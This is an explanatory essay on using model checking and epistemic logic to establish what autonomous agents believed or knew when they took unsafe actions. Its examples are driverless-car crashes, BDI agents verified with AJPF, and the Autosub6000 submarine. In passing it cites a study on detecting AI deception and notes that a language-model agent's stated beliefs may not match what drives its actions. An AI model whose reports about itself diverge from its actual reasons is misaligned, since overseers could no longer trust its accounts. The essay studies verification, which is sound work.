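# Formally verifying what an autonomous agent believed when it took an unsafe action

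## The question and the basic ideas of belief and model checking

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish what a system can and cannot do. Hardware and software companies apply it to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Researchers have extended it to autonomous systems, which decide for themselves what to do and when. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) point out that engineers ask what ordinary software does and when, but with an autonomous system they also ask why it chose a particular action. The answer depends partly on what the system believed when it chose. If the choice was dangerous, investigators will want to know whether the system recognised the risk and went ahead anyway, or was wrong about its surroundings.

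Suppose a driverless car enters a junction while a van is crossing it. There are four possible explanations. The car's software may have wrongly believed that the junction was clear (a false belief). It may have had no belief about whether the junction was clear and driven in by default (no belief). It may have registered the van and the danger but continued anyway (a disregarded risk). Or the car's sensors may have supplied data that implied the van was there, but no part of the software drew that conclusion (unused data).

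Real accidents do not always fit just one of these categories. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her about six seconds before the impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could not classify anything away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. For five seconds it switched between "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object", and at every switch it treated her as a new object and lost her earlier track. Up to this point, the case is one of unused data. But 1.3 seconds before the impact, Fortune (2018) reported, the system determined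 that the car needed emergency braking, and the automatic braking was off. From then on the case looks more like a disregarded risk, though the disregard lay in the car's design and not in any choice its software made. A question about what the system believed therefore has to specify what the belief was about and at which second it was held.

The right repair depends on what the agent believed when it acted. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, agreed to a software recall because its cars would slow or stop for a school bus and then keep going. The company had found a contributing software issue and updated the cars on 17 November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with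 active signals. The assistant replied "No", the NTSB found, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A patch for cars that stop and then wrongly drive on may not prevent errors caused by a person's false answer. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the recall had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, but that count alone does not show which explanation fits each incident.

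Certification depends on the same distinction. Fisher and colleagues observe that regulators certifying an aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep it safe, and do not examine the pilot's choices further. When a program makes the decisions, regulators can examine how it chooses and ask for evidence that it never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe.

The question also matters for liability. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated car that perceives another car's right-turn signal and enters a junction without the right of way. The other car goes straight on and they collide. A careful car would have done this, and so would an impatient car indifferent to the risk, or a car designed to stage crashes for insurance money. The law would treat the three very differently, but a record of position, speed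 and time would be the same for all of them. To tell them apart, an investigator needs access to what was going on inside the software, or evidence of what the car would have done in different circumstances.

### Three things that can stand in for belief

None of this requires deciding whether a car has a mind. Philosophers disagree about what belief is even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) contrasts representationalists, who think a belief is something stored in the mind that plays a certain role in reasoning and action, with philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who think having a belief is just a pattern of behaviour. Work on autonomous systems uses both ideas and a third from logic.

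A *stored belief* is a statement in an agent program's belief base, which the program uses to choose its actions. An engineer can print out the belief. It may be false, and the belief base may lack things the program should have recorded.

*Informational knowledge* does not depend on any such statement. An agent knows a fact this way if the fact holds in every possible state of the system that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe cannot see her yard but hears a hen that clucks all the time. There may also be a dog, which never barks. Every yard compatible with what she hears has a hen, but only some have a dog, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. Knowledge of this kind is always true. The agent also counts as knowing everything that follows from what it knows,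 even if it has not worked it out, which logicians call the problem of logical omniscience.

A *functional belief* is one that an observer ascribes to a system because its choices, in actual and altered situations, fit having that belief. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) give a precise version in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. Their example is a game in which the first player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and either defends or retreats. The second player sees this move but not the first player's strength, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. In equilibrium, the first player always defends and the second attacks only after a retreat. When the first player is weak,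 the second still doesn't attack. It would have done the same had it observed that its opponent was strong, and would have attacked had it observed weakness, so under the definition it falsely believes that its opponent is strong. The definition can be applied without examining the player's internal workings, but it doesn't capture the degree of belief, which here would be a probability of 0.9.

Suppose that low sun blinds the camera at the junction, so no entry about the van reaches the belief base. The radar has recorded an echo that only a vehicle in the junction could produce, but nothing in the software interprets it. The program's rule is to drive in unless the belief base contains "junction occupied", so the car drives in. The three senses of belief give different answers about what the car believed at that moment. It had no stored belief about whether the junction was occupied. In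 the informational sense, it knew that the junction was occupied, because every state compatible with its data has a vehicle there. In the functional sense, it believed that the junction was clear, because it drove in as it would have on observing an empty junction and would have stopped on observing the van.

The same exercise works for the other explanations. The table rests on three assumptions. In the cases of false belief and no belief, the sensor readings showed no sign of the van. An "occupied" entry appears only when the junction really is occupied. A car that disregards the risk would have driven in whatever it observed.

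| Explanation | Stored belief | Informational knowledge that the junction is occupied | Functional belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | "clear" | no | clear |
| No belief | none | no | clear |
| Disregarded risk | "occupied" | yes | none |
| Unused data | none | yes | clear |

No single column separates all four explanations. The belief base looks the same for a car with no belief as for a car with unused data. Informational knowledge does not separate unused data from a disregarded risk, although people usually judge these very differently. The functional test singles out the disregarded risk, but only by finding no belief there. It does so because behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs, which is an old objection to behavioural accounts of belief. For example, a person who expects rain and likes getting wet leaves the umbrella at home. Similarly, a car that registers the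 van and drives in anyway behaves as it would have with no van there, so an investigator would have to find some other behaviour that did respond to the van, such as sounding the horn. Stored belief and informational knowledge together separate all four explanations, as long as there is a belief base to read.

### How model checking works

An engineer might want to know, before any car is on the road, whether the crash at the junction can happen. Testing tries only some situations, whereas model checking automatically covers every run of a model. Researchers in the United States and France proposed model checking independently in the early 1980s. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes its ingredients: a finite set of states, the transitions from each state to its possible successors, the basic facts true in each state, and a formula to check.

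A small model of the junction uses three yes-or-no facts: whether the van is in the junction, whether the belief base contains "junction occupied", and whether the car is in the junction. A state is one combination of the three, so there are eight states. The van may arrive or leave at any step. The belief base lags one step behind the van. A car outside the junction drives in at the next step unless the belief base contains "junction occupied", and one step later it is outside again. At the start, the car is outside and the belief base is correct. A run is any endless sequence of states that begins this way and follows these transitions.

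The formulas come from temporal logic, a logic for change over time. "Always p" is true of a run if p holds in every state of it, and "eventually p" is true if p holds in the present state or some later one. A model satisfies a formula if all of its runs do. To check the safety property "always, the van and the car are not both in the junction", a checker can work backwards from the states in which both are in the junction, add every state with a transition into that set, and repeat until the set stops growing. If the set then includes a possible starting state, the property fails. Here the first round adds a starting state, because the van and the car can both enter in the same step from an empty junction and an empty belief base. The checker returns this two-state sequence as a *counterexample*, a run that violates the formula.

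"Always, if the car is outside, it eventually drives in" also fails. The counterexample is a loop in which the van has broken down in the junction and the car waits forever. However, every run satisfies "always, if the car is outside and the belief base contains 'junction occupied', the car is still outside at the next step". So the car can crash, but never by driving in when the program believes the junction is occupied. Fisher and colleagues run checks of this kind on the agent program itself, using an added operator that reads the belief base.

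A model with eight states is easy to check, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, and 30 such variables give 2³⁰, about a billion. This growth, typically exponential in the number of components or variables, is called *state-space explosion*. Clarke and colleagues suggest that listing the states may work for systems with about a million of them, or 20 variables. Symbolic methods, which describe large sets of states compactly, raised the limit to 10²⁰ states and later past 10¹²⁰, or some 400 variables, by exploiting regularities in circuits and protocols. For comparison, a ten-by-ten-pixel grey image with 256 shades can take 2⁸⁰⁰ values.

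Engineers therefore simplify the system before checking it. Fisher and colleagues leave the continuous control of the vehicle to other methods and check only the part that makes the high-level decisions, which typically receives a yes-or-no alert instead of raw sensor values. If a simplified model preserves every run of the original, whatever holds in all of its runs also holds in all runs of the original. But it may also have extra runs, and so produce counterexamples that the real system could never follow. All of this assumes that the original model is faithful to the real system. In 2009 Sifakis wrote that nobody yet knew how to model hardware and software together as faithfully as either alone, which is a serious reservation for cars.

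### All runs and one run

Verification before deployment concerns all runs of a system, while an investigation after an accident concerns only the run that happened, which investigators usually have to reconstruct from logs. Judson and colleagues argue that verification cannot make investigation unnecessary, because no algorithm can verify every program, verification often takes too much computation even where it is possible in principle, and many decisions have no agreed statement of correct behaviour.

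A proof can still save the investigator some work. If engineers have proved that the car never enters a junction while it has "junction occupied" stored as a belief, then after a crash the investigator can rule out, before opening the log, that the car disregarded a stored belief about the risk. This holds only if the car was running the program they verified and their model matched it. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that if an agent provably never chooses what it believes to be unsafe, an unsafe outcome must come from inaccurate beliefs about the world, and the agent is "innocent".

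That word seems too generous. The proof does not rule out that the agent had a false belief, had no belief or failed to use its data, and a developer may be badly at fault in any of these cases. Worse, a program that never records a danger passes the check, because it cannot act against a belief it never forms. For most of those six seconds in Tempe, Uber's software was not overriding any conclusion it had reached. Fisher and colleagues accept that the accuracy of an agent's beliefs needs a separate analysis, which they leave aside. A counterexample establishes less than a proof. It shows that the program can fail in a certain way, but the investigator still has to compare it with the log to find out whether that is what happened.

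Two questions remain open. The first is whether any of these methods can establish that a system knew of a risk, rather than only rule out that it knew. The second is how far the methods apply to systems whose decision rules nobody wrote by hand. A learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that training produced and that is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, has no belief base to print out. An agent that runs on a language model produces plenty of text about what it believes, but that text may not match whatever drives its actions.

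## Agent programs with written beliefs: satellites, rescue robots and cruise control

Some agent programs have a belief base that an investigator can print out. Many of them follow the *BDI* architecture, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are statements the agent stores about itself and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals. Intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing and the steps it has chosen to reach them.

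Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verified three systems: a pair of rescue robots, a group of satellites and a car's cruise control. They wrote the agents in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language in which the programmer supplies initial beliefs, initial goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger (usually a new goal or belief), a guard that lists what the agent must and must not believe, and a body of steps. In the cruise-control agent, the goal of driving at the speed limit triggers a plan whose guard is "believes it can accelerate" and whose body is "accelerate, then wait".

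The interpreter runs the program in cycles. In each cycle, it fetches the current perceptions, adds them to the belief base and deletes earlier perceptions that have stopped arriving. It then selects an intention and a plan whose trigger and guard fit, and carries out the plan's next step, which may be an action, a new goal or a change to the belief base. Unlike a belief that came from perception, a belief that a plan added stays until some plan removes it.

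The perceptions come from an *abstraction layer*, separate code that sits between the sensors and the agent and turns numbers such as fuel pressures into statements such as "thruster x is broken".

### How AJPF checks a program

Dennis and colleagues check Gwendolen programs with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which extends a model checker for Java programs. It is a *program model checker*, which means it explores runs of the executable program rather than of a separate model. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) explain how it works in *Model checking agent programming languages*.

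The formulas combine temporal logic with operators for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and last action. "The car believes safe" is true in a state if "safe" follows from the belief base and the program's deduction rules. The interpreter uses the same procedure to test the guards of plans, so the beliefs the checker examines are exactly those the program uses to choose a plan. AJPF checks these stored beliefs and does not calculate informational knowledge.

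The checker can't include a real road or orbit, so the engineers replace it with random input. They list every perception the abstraction layer could deliver, and whenever the agent acts, it receives a random selection of them. AJPF explores every possible selection, which means 2ⁿ branches each time for n yes-or-no perceptions. A proof therefore holds whatever the sensors report, provided that the list is complete.

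To test a formula, AJPF builds an automaton that recognises runs violating it, and advances this automaton alongside the program, normally once per reasoning cycle. A run violates "whenever the car accelerates, it believes safe" if it reaches a state in which the car has accelerated and "safe" does not follow from the car's beliefs. If AJPF finds such a run, it returns the run as a counterexample. When it reaches a state it has already explored, it goes back to the last fork with an untried branch. The formula is proved once no untried branches are left.

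### Rescue robots and satellites

In the first scenario an earthquake has buried people under rubble. One robot searches a grid of squares, and another lifts the rubble when the first reports a survivor. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the searching robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. They also proved, for a three-by-three grid, that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square.

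Neither result guarantees that the robot finds anyone. With three added assumptions, an automatic theorem prover derived that the robot eventually finds the human. The assumptions are that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two share a square, that its beliefs about its own position are correct, and that the human does not move. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the human might never be in the same square at the same time.

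If the robot is in a square and does not believe a human is there, a plan in its code also adds the belief that the square is empty before the robot moves on. So if rubble hides a survivor from the sensor, an investigator who later inspects the belief base will find a false belief that the square is empty, rather than no belief about it, even though the sensor only failed to detect anyone.

The satellite program was a harder test, because the team had not originally written it with verification in mind. Each satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch if one ruptures. A leader agent assigns the satellites their positions in a formation. The team had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures, and on a physical test rig.

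Model checking still found errors. The program had no plan for some cases in which information changed quickly, such as a thruster that reported a new fault after a successful repair. *Verifying autonomous systems* mentions another error, in which a satellite that was ordered to move elsewhere while returning to its path could end up trying to reach two places at once.

Dennis and colleagues give state counts and running times for the satellites only. These are some of them:

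| Property proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, and if planning and movement succeed, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| If any thruster may break and planning succeeds, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If only thruster x may break, repairs always work, and planning and movement succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
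| A satellite tells the leader it is in position only if it believes so | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| If all satellites respond, then whenever the leader believes they form a square, it eventually believes they form a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The proof about repairs covers only thruster x because adding the conditions for y and z made the automaton too large to build in reasonable time. If a satellite were lost after a fault in thruster y, that proof would not help the investigator. The result about reports to the leader is useful after an accident because it means that a false report must come from a false belief, and that the satellite cannot have reported something its own belief base contradicted.

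### A cruise-control program and a faulty version of it

The third scenario is a car that should drive at the speed limit without getting too close to the car in front. Its agent can receive four perceptions: the gap is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. AJPF explores all 16 combinations, including those in which the driver accelerates and brakes at once. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the car accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They also proved that a version that can change lanes moves left or right only if it believes doing so is safe.

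A smaller program shows what such a proof involves. It has one possible perception, "safe", and two plans:

```
1. if it believes "safe":           accelerate
2. if it does not believe "safe":   brake
```

The belief base starts empty. In every cycle, the program updates its beliefs, takes the first plan whose guard holds and performs one action. At the end of each cycle, the checker tests the formula "if the last action was to accelerate, the program believes safe". At that point, either "safe" has arrived and the car has accelerated, or "safe" has not arrived and the car has braked. The formula is true in both cases, so it holds in every run.

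Now suppose that a programmer wants a smoother ride and makes the car wait for one cycle before it accelerates. The program stores a note, "can accelerate", and uses it in the next cycle:

```
1. if it believes "can accelerate": accelerate, delete "can accelerate"
2. if it believes "safe":           keep speed, add "can accelerate"
3. if it does not believe "safe":   brake
```

Four states can now occur at the end of a cycle, and the formula is false in one of them. The checker would return this run:

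| Cycle | Perception | Beliefs when it chooses | Plan and action | Formula at end of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "safe" | "safe" | 2: keep speed, add "can accelerate" | true |
| 2 | none (the car in front has braked) | "can accelerate" | 1: accelerate, delete "can accelerate" | false |

The note was correct when the program stored it but out of date by the time the program used it. In the junction example's terms, this is a false belief. It is also a case of unused data, because "safe" had already disappeared from the belief base and plan 1 does not check for it. The original Gwendolen code prevents this error by using a deduction rule to derive "can accelerate" afresh from "safe" each time.

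The order of the plans matters too. In cycle 2, the guards of plans 1 and 3 both hold. If the programmer moved plan 3 to the top, the car would brake, and the formula would hold in every run. But Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues point out in *CAN-verify* that Gwendolen always takes the first applicable plan, whereas the definitions of BDI languages usually allow any applicable plan. Under that looser rule, the reordered program could still accelerate on the outdated note, so a proof about the program applies only to the way a particular interpreter runs it.

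### Three formulas that are easy to confuse

Dennis and colleagues express the requirement that an agent never chooses what it believes to be unsafe as □B¬bad, where □ means "always", B "the agent believes" and ¬ "not". Read literally, the formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. They paraphrase it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which would be □¬B bad. The original requirement, the formula and the paraphrase are not equivalent.

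In the next table, "bad" means the gap is too short for the car to accelerate safely. The last column adds the property that Dennis and colleagues proved for the car. Each row describes one moment, and a property that fails at any moment of a run fails for the whole run.

| Belief about the gap, and action | Always believes not-bad | Never believes bad | Never does what it believes unsafe | Accelerates only if it believes this is safe |
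|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long enough; accelerates | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| No belief; accelerates | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| Too short; brakes | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Too short; accelerates | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The formula and its paraphrase differ for an agent that has no belief about the gap. Such an agent believes neither that the gap is long enough nor that it is too short. Dennis and colleagues built AJPF to distinguish not believing a statement from believing that it is false. In the later *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster write the property as □¬B bad, which matches the paraphrase.

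Neither version suits an investigation. A good cruise control will often believe that the gap is too short and brake, which violates both formulas. "Never does what it believes unsafe" allows this behaviour, but any program that never records a danger, such as the faulty one above, also satisfies it.

The property that Dennis and colleagues proved for the car is the best of the four for this purpose. It requires the agent to believe that accelerating is safe before the car accelerates, so it rules out acting in ignorance as well as acting against a warning. *Verifying autonomous systems* reports a proof of the same form for an unmanned aircraft, showing that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi.

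### From a proof and a log to a single event

Suppose a car with the correct two-plan program has hit the car in front, and its log shows that it accelerated just before. Because of the proof, the investigator knows that the belief base contained "safe" when the car accelerated, even if the log did not save the beliefs. The investigator still has to find out why "safe" was there. If the recorded positions and speeds did not meet the condition for a safe gap, the error was in the abstraction layer. If they did meet it, either the measurements were wrong or something happened that the condition does not allow for.

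If the log instead shows that the car accelerated without believing "safe", then either the car was not running the verified program or there was a fault in the interpreter, the hardware or the log itself.

It is harder to show that an agent did know of a risk. The log would have to contain a belief in the danger at the moment of the action, and the cruise-control agent has no statement for danger. It receives "safe" if the gap is long enough and otherwise receives nothing. Its belief base is therefore the same when the gap is too short as when the sensor has failed. To let investigators tell a disregarded risk from ignorance, designers should have the program store "unsafe" as a separate statement.

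### What the word "unsafe" refers to

*Verifying autonomous systems* contains a more ambitious formula: if an agent believes that achieving a goal would eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend that goal. This is close to what people mean by not knowingly doing harm. But AJPF's language does not allow "eventually" inside a belief, so AJPF cannot check the formula as written. Instead, the programmer has to supply a ready-made statement such as "safe" or "unsafe".

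The main objection to reading an agent's attitudes directly from its code is that the proof is about a label. If the programmer replaced "safe" with "p17" throughout the program and the formula, AJPF would give the same result. The label's meaning depends on the programmer and the abstraction layer, and in practice it can be narrower than the word suggests.

For example, the satellites' abstraction layer adds the belief "thruster x is broken" when the pressure in the thruster's output fuel line falls below 1, so the belief is really about pressure. After a switch to the second fuel line, the layer waits a while and then removes the belief without measuring whether the switch worked. If the pressure is still low, the belief returns with the next thruster reading, but until then the satellite has a broken thruster and no stored belief that the thruster is broken. An investigator who looked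 only at the agent's plans would miss this.

For the car, "safe" stands for an inequality. Suppose that the car behind accelerates as hard as it can for one reaction time and then brakes, while the car in front brakes as hard as possible. The gap is safe if the car behind would still stop short of the car in front. Let the rear car have position x and speed v, and the front car position X and speed V. Let A be the maximum acceleration, ε the reaction time, b the braking that the rear car can count on and B the hardest possible braking. The equations of motion then give

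x + v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) < X + V²/2B.

If a programmer forgot the term εv, which accounts for the distance the car covers at its present speed during the reaction time, the required gap would come out too short. The error would be 21 metres at 30 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s. AJPF would still prove that the agent accelerates only when it believes "safe".

Engineers can verify the abstraction layer separately, and in this case most of the work already existed. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to show that cars that keep the safe distance do not collide. They proved this first for two cars in one lane, then for any number of cars and lanes. Dennis and colleagues say that they aimed only to show that the agent keeps to those constraints, and that they assume "safe" is calculated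 correctly. Someone who tried to repeat the KeYmaera proof without the term εv would fail and so discover the mistake.

For the cruise control, the reply succeeds in theory. Together, the two proofs connect the label to actual collisions, provided that the measurements are accurate and the cars behave as the equations assume. Measurements are never perfectly accurate, but engineers can quantify the error, as Dennis and colleagues did for an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects only 90% of impending collisions. AJPF proved that if the agent believes a collision is coming, it eventually takes evasive action. PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, calculated that the aircraft evades a detectable collision with a probability of 0.9. In this model, then, the aircraft fails to evade only when the agent lacks the belief that a collision is coming.

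Verification helps less when the label is accurate but stands for the wrong thing. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) wrote a Gwendolen agent for a simulated taxi that has to choose what to hit when a crash is unavoidable. They proved that the agent picks an obstacle with a low damage level if there is one, and otherwise one with a moderate level if there is one. The levels refer to damage to the taxi, and the simulated obstacles have no other features. On a real road, a cyclist would probably have a lower damage level than a concrete wall, so the agent would hit the cyclist rather than the wall, even though the proof was valid and the classification accurate.

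An investigator can read from the code which statements an agent stored and how it used them, but must also read the abstraction layer to find out what the statements were about. The people who specified the agent have to judge whether "low damage" was the right criterion for the agent to use.

### What the checks cost

AJPF is slow. Dennis and colleagues compared it with SPIN, a widely used model checker, on a program in which two robots collect and burn rubbish. An earlier translation of the program into SPIN's input language had needed 333,413 states and 65 seconds to verify one property. AJPF needed only 23,655 states for the same property but took nine hours, or about 1.4 seconds per state compared with about 0.2 milliseconds in SPIN. This is mainly because each step of the agent involves many Java instructions, all of which AJPF runs on a slow virtual machine. The number of states also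 grew exponentially as the team added agents to its other test programs.

One remedy is to use AJPF only to generate the model and let a faster tool check it. Dennis and colleagues tried this with SPIN on six increasingly complex properties of a satellite leader. For a single property it saved almost nothing:

| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF generates the model | SPIN checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
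| Simplest | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| Second most complex | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| Most complex | ran out of memory for its call stack | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

The saving comes from reusing the model. AJPF alone took about 80 minutes for the first five properties. Going by the reported times, generating one model that covers all six properties and running SPIN six times should take about 23 minutes. But a certification authority may then want evidence that both AJPF and SPIN are reliable. Exporting to PRISM was quick for the unmanned aircraft, but those models were tiny. AJPF generated the largest, which had 408 states, in 19 seconds, and PRISM checked it in 1.3 seconds.

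Other groups have tried to make such checks easier or faster. Xu and colleagues built their tool for programmers with no training in verification, who can write requirements in a restricted form of English. In one example, a drone analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. The tool found that the mission did not always succeed, probably because the two tasks competed for memory and storage. Doing one after the other solved the problem. State-space explosion also limits their tool. For a robot that patrols a building, the time needed to construct the model rose from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours as they added floors.

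In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) translate programs written in vGOAL, a different BDI language, into models for two established checkers, NuSMV for ordinary properties and Storm for probabilities. They prove that the models are equivalent to the programs, and they tested the method on a real logistics system with three mobile robots. They criticise AJPF for exploring the whole state space again for every property, and describe case studies in the field as still "relatively simple and conceptual". That description also seems to fit the satellites and the cruise control. The proofs are exact, but they cover small decision programs that receive a handful of yes-or-no perceptions.

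## What a submarine's controllers could know: the Autosub6000 study

Most control software has no belief base to inspect. Autosub6000 is an unmanned submarine that surveys the sea floor at depths of several thousand metres. Separate control nodes handle its navigation, batteries, obstacle avoidance and other tasks. Its engineering model describes them as state machines, which have a current state and rules for changing it but no stored statements about the world. *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2011) nevertheless proves what some of these nodes know, using informational knowledge, which does not depend on stored statements.

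### How a checker decides what an agent knows

This definition needs a model in which each agent has its own state. Ezekiel and Lomuscio describe the usual one, an *interpreted system*, in *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*. Each agent has a finite set of *local states*, and its local state at any moment contains all the information available to it. A rule fixes which actions it may take in each local state. A *global state* consists of one local state for every agent and one for the environment. At each step, the joint action of the agents and the environment determines the next global state. A global state is *reachable* if some run leads to it from a starting state.

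Two global states are *indistinguishable* to an agent if its local state is the same in both. The formula Kᵢφ, "agent i knows φ", is true in a global state if φ is true in every reachable global state that agent i cannot distinguish from it. Epistemic model checking tests formulas that combine K with temporal operators.

The eight-state junction model shows how a checker evaluates K. Let the car be an agent whose local state consists of its belief base and its position, and let the van belong to the environment. All eight states are reachable. To find out where the car knows that the junction is occupied, the checker follows a procedure that Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, set out:

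1. Collect the states in which the junction is not occupied. There are four.
2. Collect every state that the car cannot distinguish from one of these.
3. Return the states that remain.

For every combination of belief base and car position, there is one state with the van in the junction and one without it. Step 2 therefore collects all eight states and step 3 returns none, so the car never knows that the junction is occupied. When its belief base contains "junction occupied" and the van is there, the belief is true but is not knowledge, because the entry is one step old and the van could have left since.

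### The faults and the formulas

Autosub6000 had spent 24 hours under Arctic sea ice and travelled 30 kilometres under an Antarctic ice shelf, out of range of its ship and where it could not be rescued. Ezekiel and colleagues wanted to know how it would cope with faults on such missions. They built a 15,000-line engineering model with help from the submarine's designers. A compiler translated it into the input language of MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. The translated model had 27 agents, including the physical environment and a person watching from the ship.

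A second compiler added the faults by creating, for each one, an extra agent that can trigger it. While the trigger is off, the system behaves as before. The model then contains runs with and without the fault. A control node knows that a fault has occurred only if its local state rules out every fault-free possibility.

The team and the engineers chose 13 faults. Some were internal, such as a low battery or an avoidance manoeuvre that has gone on too long. Others were hazards the submarine is supposed to handle, such as an object in its path. The team wrote 85 formulas, and MCMAS checked them in just under two hours. The agents' local states could combine in 6.2 × 10²⁷ ways, but only about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ of these combinations were reachable.

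The most interesting result concerns the node that controls the mission. It can end a mission early by entering a termination state, and MCMAS proved that whenever it enters the first of these, it knows that at least one of five things has happened:

- The battery is low.
- Obstacle avoidance has gone on for too long.
- The submarine has retreated from an obstacle too many times.
- The position controller is getting no instructions during avoidance.
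- The horizontal avoidance strategy has failed.

MCMAS also proved that the node does not know that any particular one of the five has happened. At least one of them has happened in every reachable global state with this local state, but for each of the five there is such a state in which it has not happened.

The *dining cryptographers*, a standard example in this field, end up in a similar position. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has already paid for their dinner. They follow a protocol of coin flips and announcements, after which a cryptographer who did not pay knows whether one of the other two did, but not which one.

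Suppose Autosub6000 ended a mission under the ice and never came back, and an investigator asks why mission control did not save power. According to the proof, mission control's state at that moment did not reveal that power was the problem, though the battery monitor may well have known. K always refers to a particular agent, so "what did the submarine know?" has no single answer. Lomuscio and Penczek's logic also includes *distributed knowledge*, which is what a group would know if its members pooled their local states. An investigator could use it to ask whether the nodes together had enough information to identify the problem.

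Ezekiel and colleagues describe the node as knowing that one of the faults "has occurred or is occurring". The underlying statement is slightly weaker than this wording. As Ezekiel and Lomuscio define the terms, it is true if the fault was triggered earlier or *can* be triggered at the present step.

Other formulas describe how information passes between the submarine's nodes. If the forward-looking echosounder knows that it has detected an object, the avoidance strategy will eventually know that either the echosounder has detected an object or the submarine has reached both its minimum ice clearance and its minimum altitude. The same knowledge then reaches the avoidance timer and three other nodes. If the submarine hit an ice wall, these proofs would count against the explanation that the warning was lost between nodes.

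They would not show that the warning arrived in time, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example in which an error is always detected, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. An engineer can set a deadline by requiring that the agent know of the error within a fixed number of steps.

### Missing states create knowledge

The results also depend on which runs the model includes. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010) point out in *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* that changing the set of possible runs can change what an agent knows. Extra runs are less of a problem for an ordinary safety property, where they can cause false alarms but never a false proof.

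If the engineers had overlooked a sixth reason for ending a mission, such as a leak, MCMAS would still have reported, wrongly, that mission control knows that one of the five listed things has happened. Leaving out a possibility makes an agent look better informed than it is, while including an impossible one makes it look worse informed. The mission-control formula contains one claim that the node knows something and five that it does not, so either mistake could make it wrong.

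During verification, Ezekiel and colleagues found and corrected bugs in their model, which they put down to their own oversights in analysing the design. They take this as further assurance that the model was valid. It is some assurance, but a possibility missing from the model can easily go unnoticed, because the formulas that depend on it come out true.

### What memory adds

What an agent knows also depends on how much of the past its local state contains. Suppose there may be a stationary rock ahead of a submarine, and only two runs are possible. In one, there is a rock, and the sonar returns an echo at step 0 and then fails, so the reading is blank from step 1 onwards. In the other, there is no rock, and the reading is blank throughout.

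*Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) defines three assumptions about an agent's memory. The agent may have only its current observation, its current observation and a clock, or the whole sequence of its observations so far. The last assumption is called *synchronous perfect recall*. The table shows whether the submarine knows if there is a rock.

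| Situation | Current reading only | Reading and clock | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, step 0 (echo) | yes | yes | yes |
| Rock, step 1 (blank) | no | no | yes |
| No rock, step 0 (blank) | no | yes | yes |
| No rock, step 1 (blank) | no | no | yes |

In the second row, the submarine has received an echo that only a rock could have produced. If it has perfect recall, it still knows about the rock after the sonar fails. If it has only its current reading, it no longer knows, because a blank reading also occurs when there is no rock. The clock helps only at step 0, when a rock would have produced an echo, so a blank reading rules one out.

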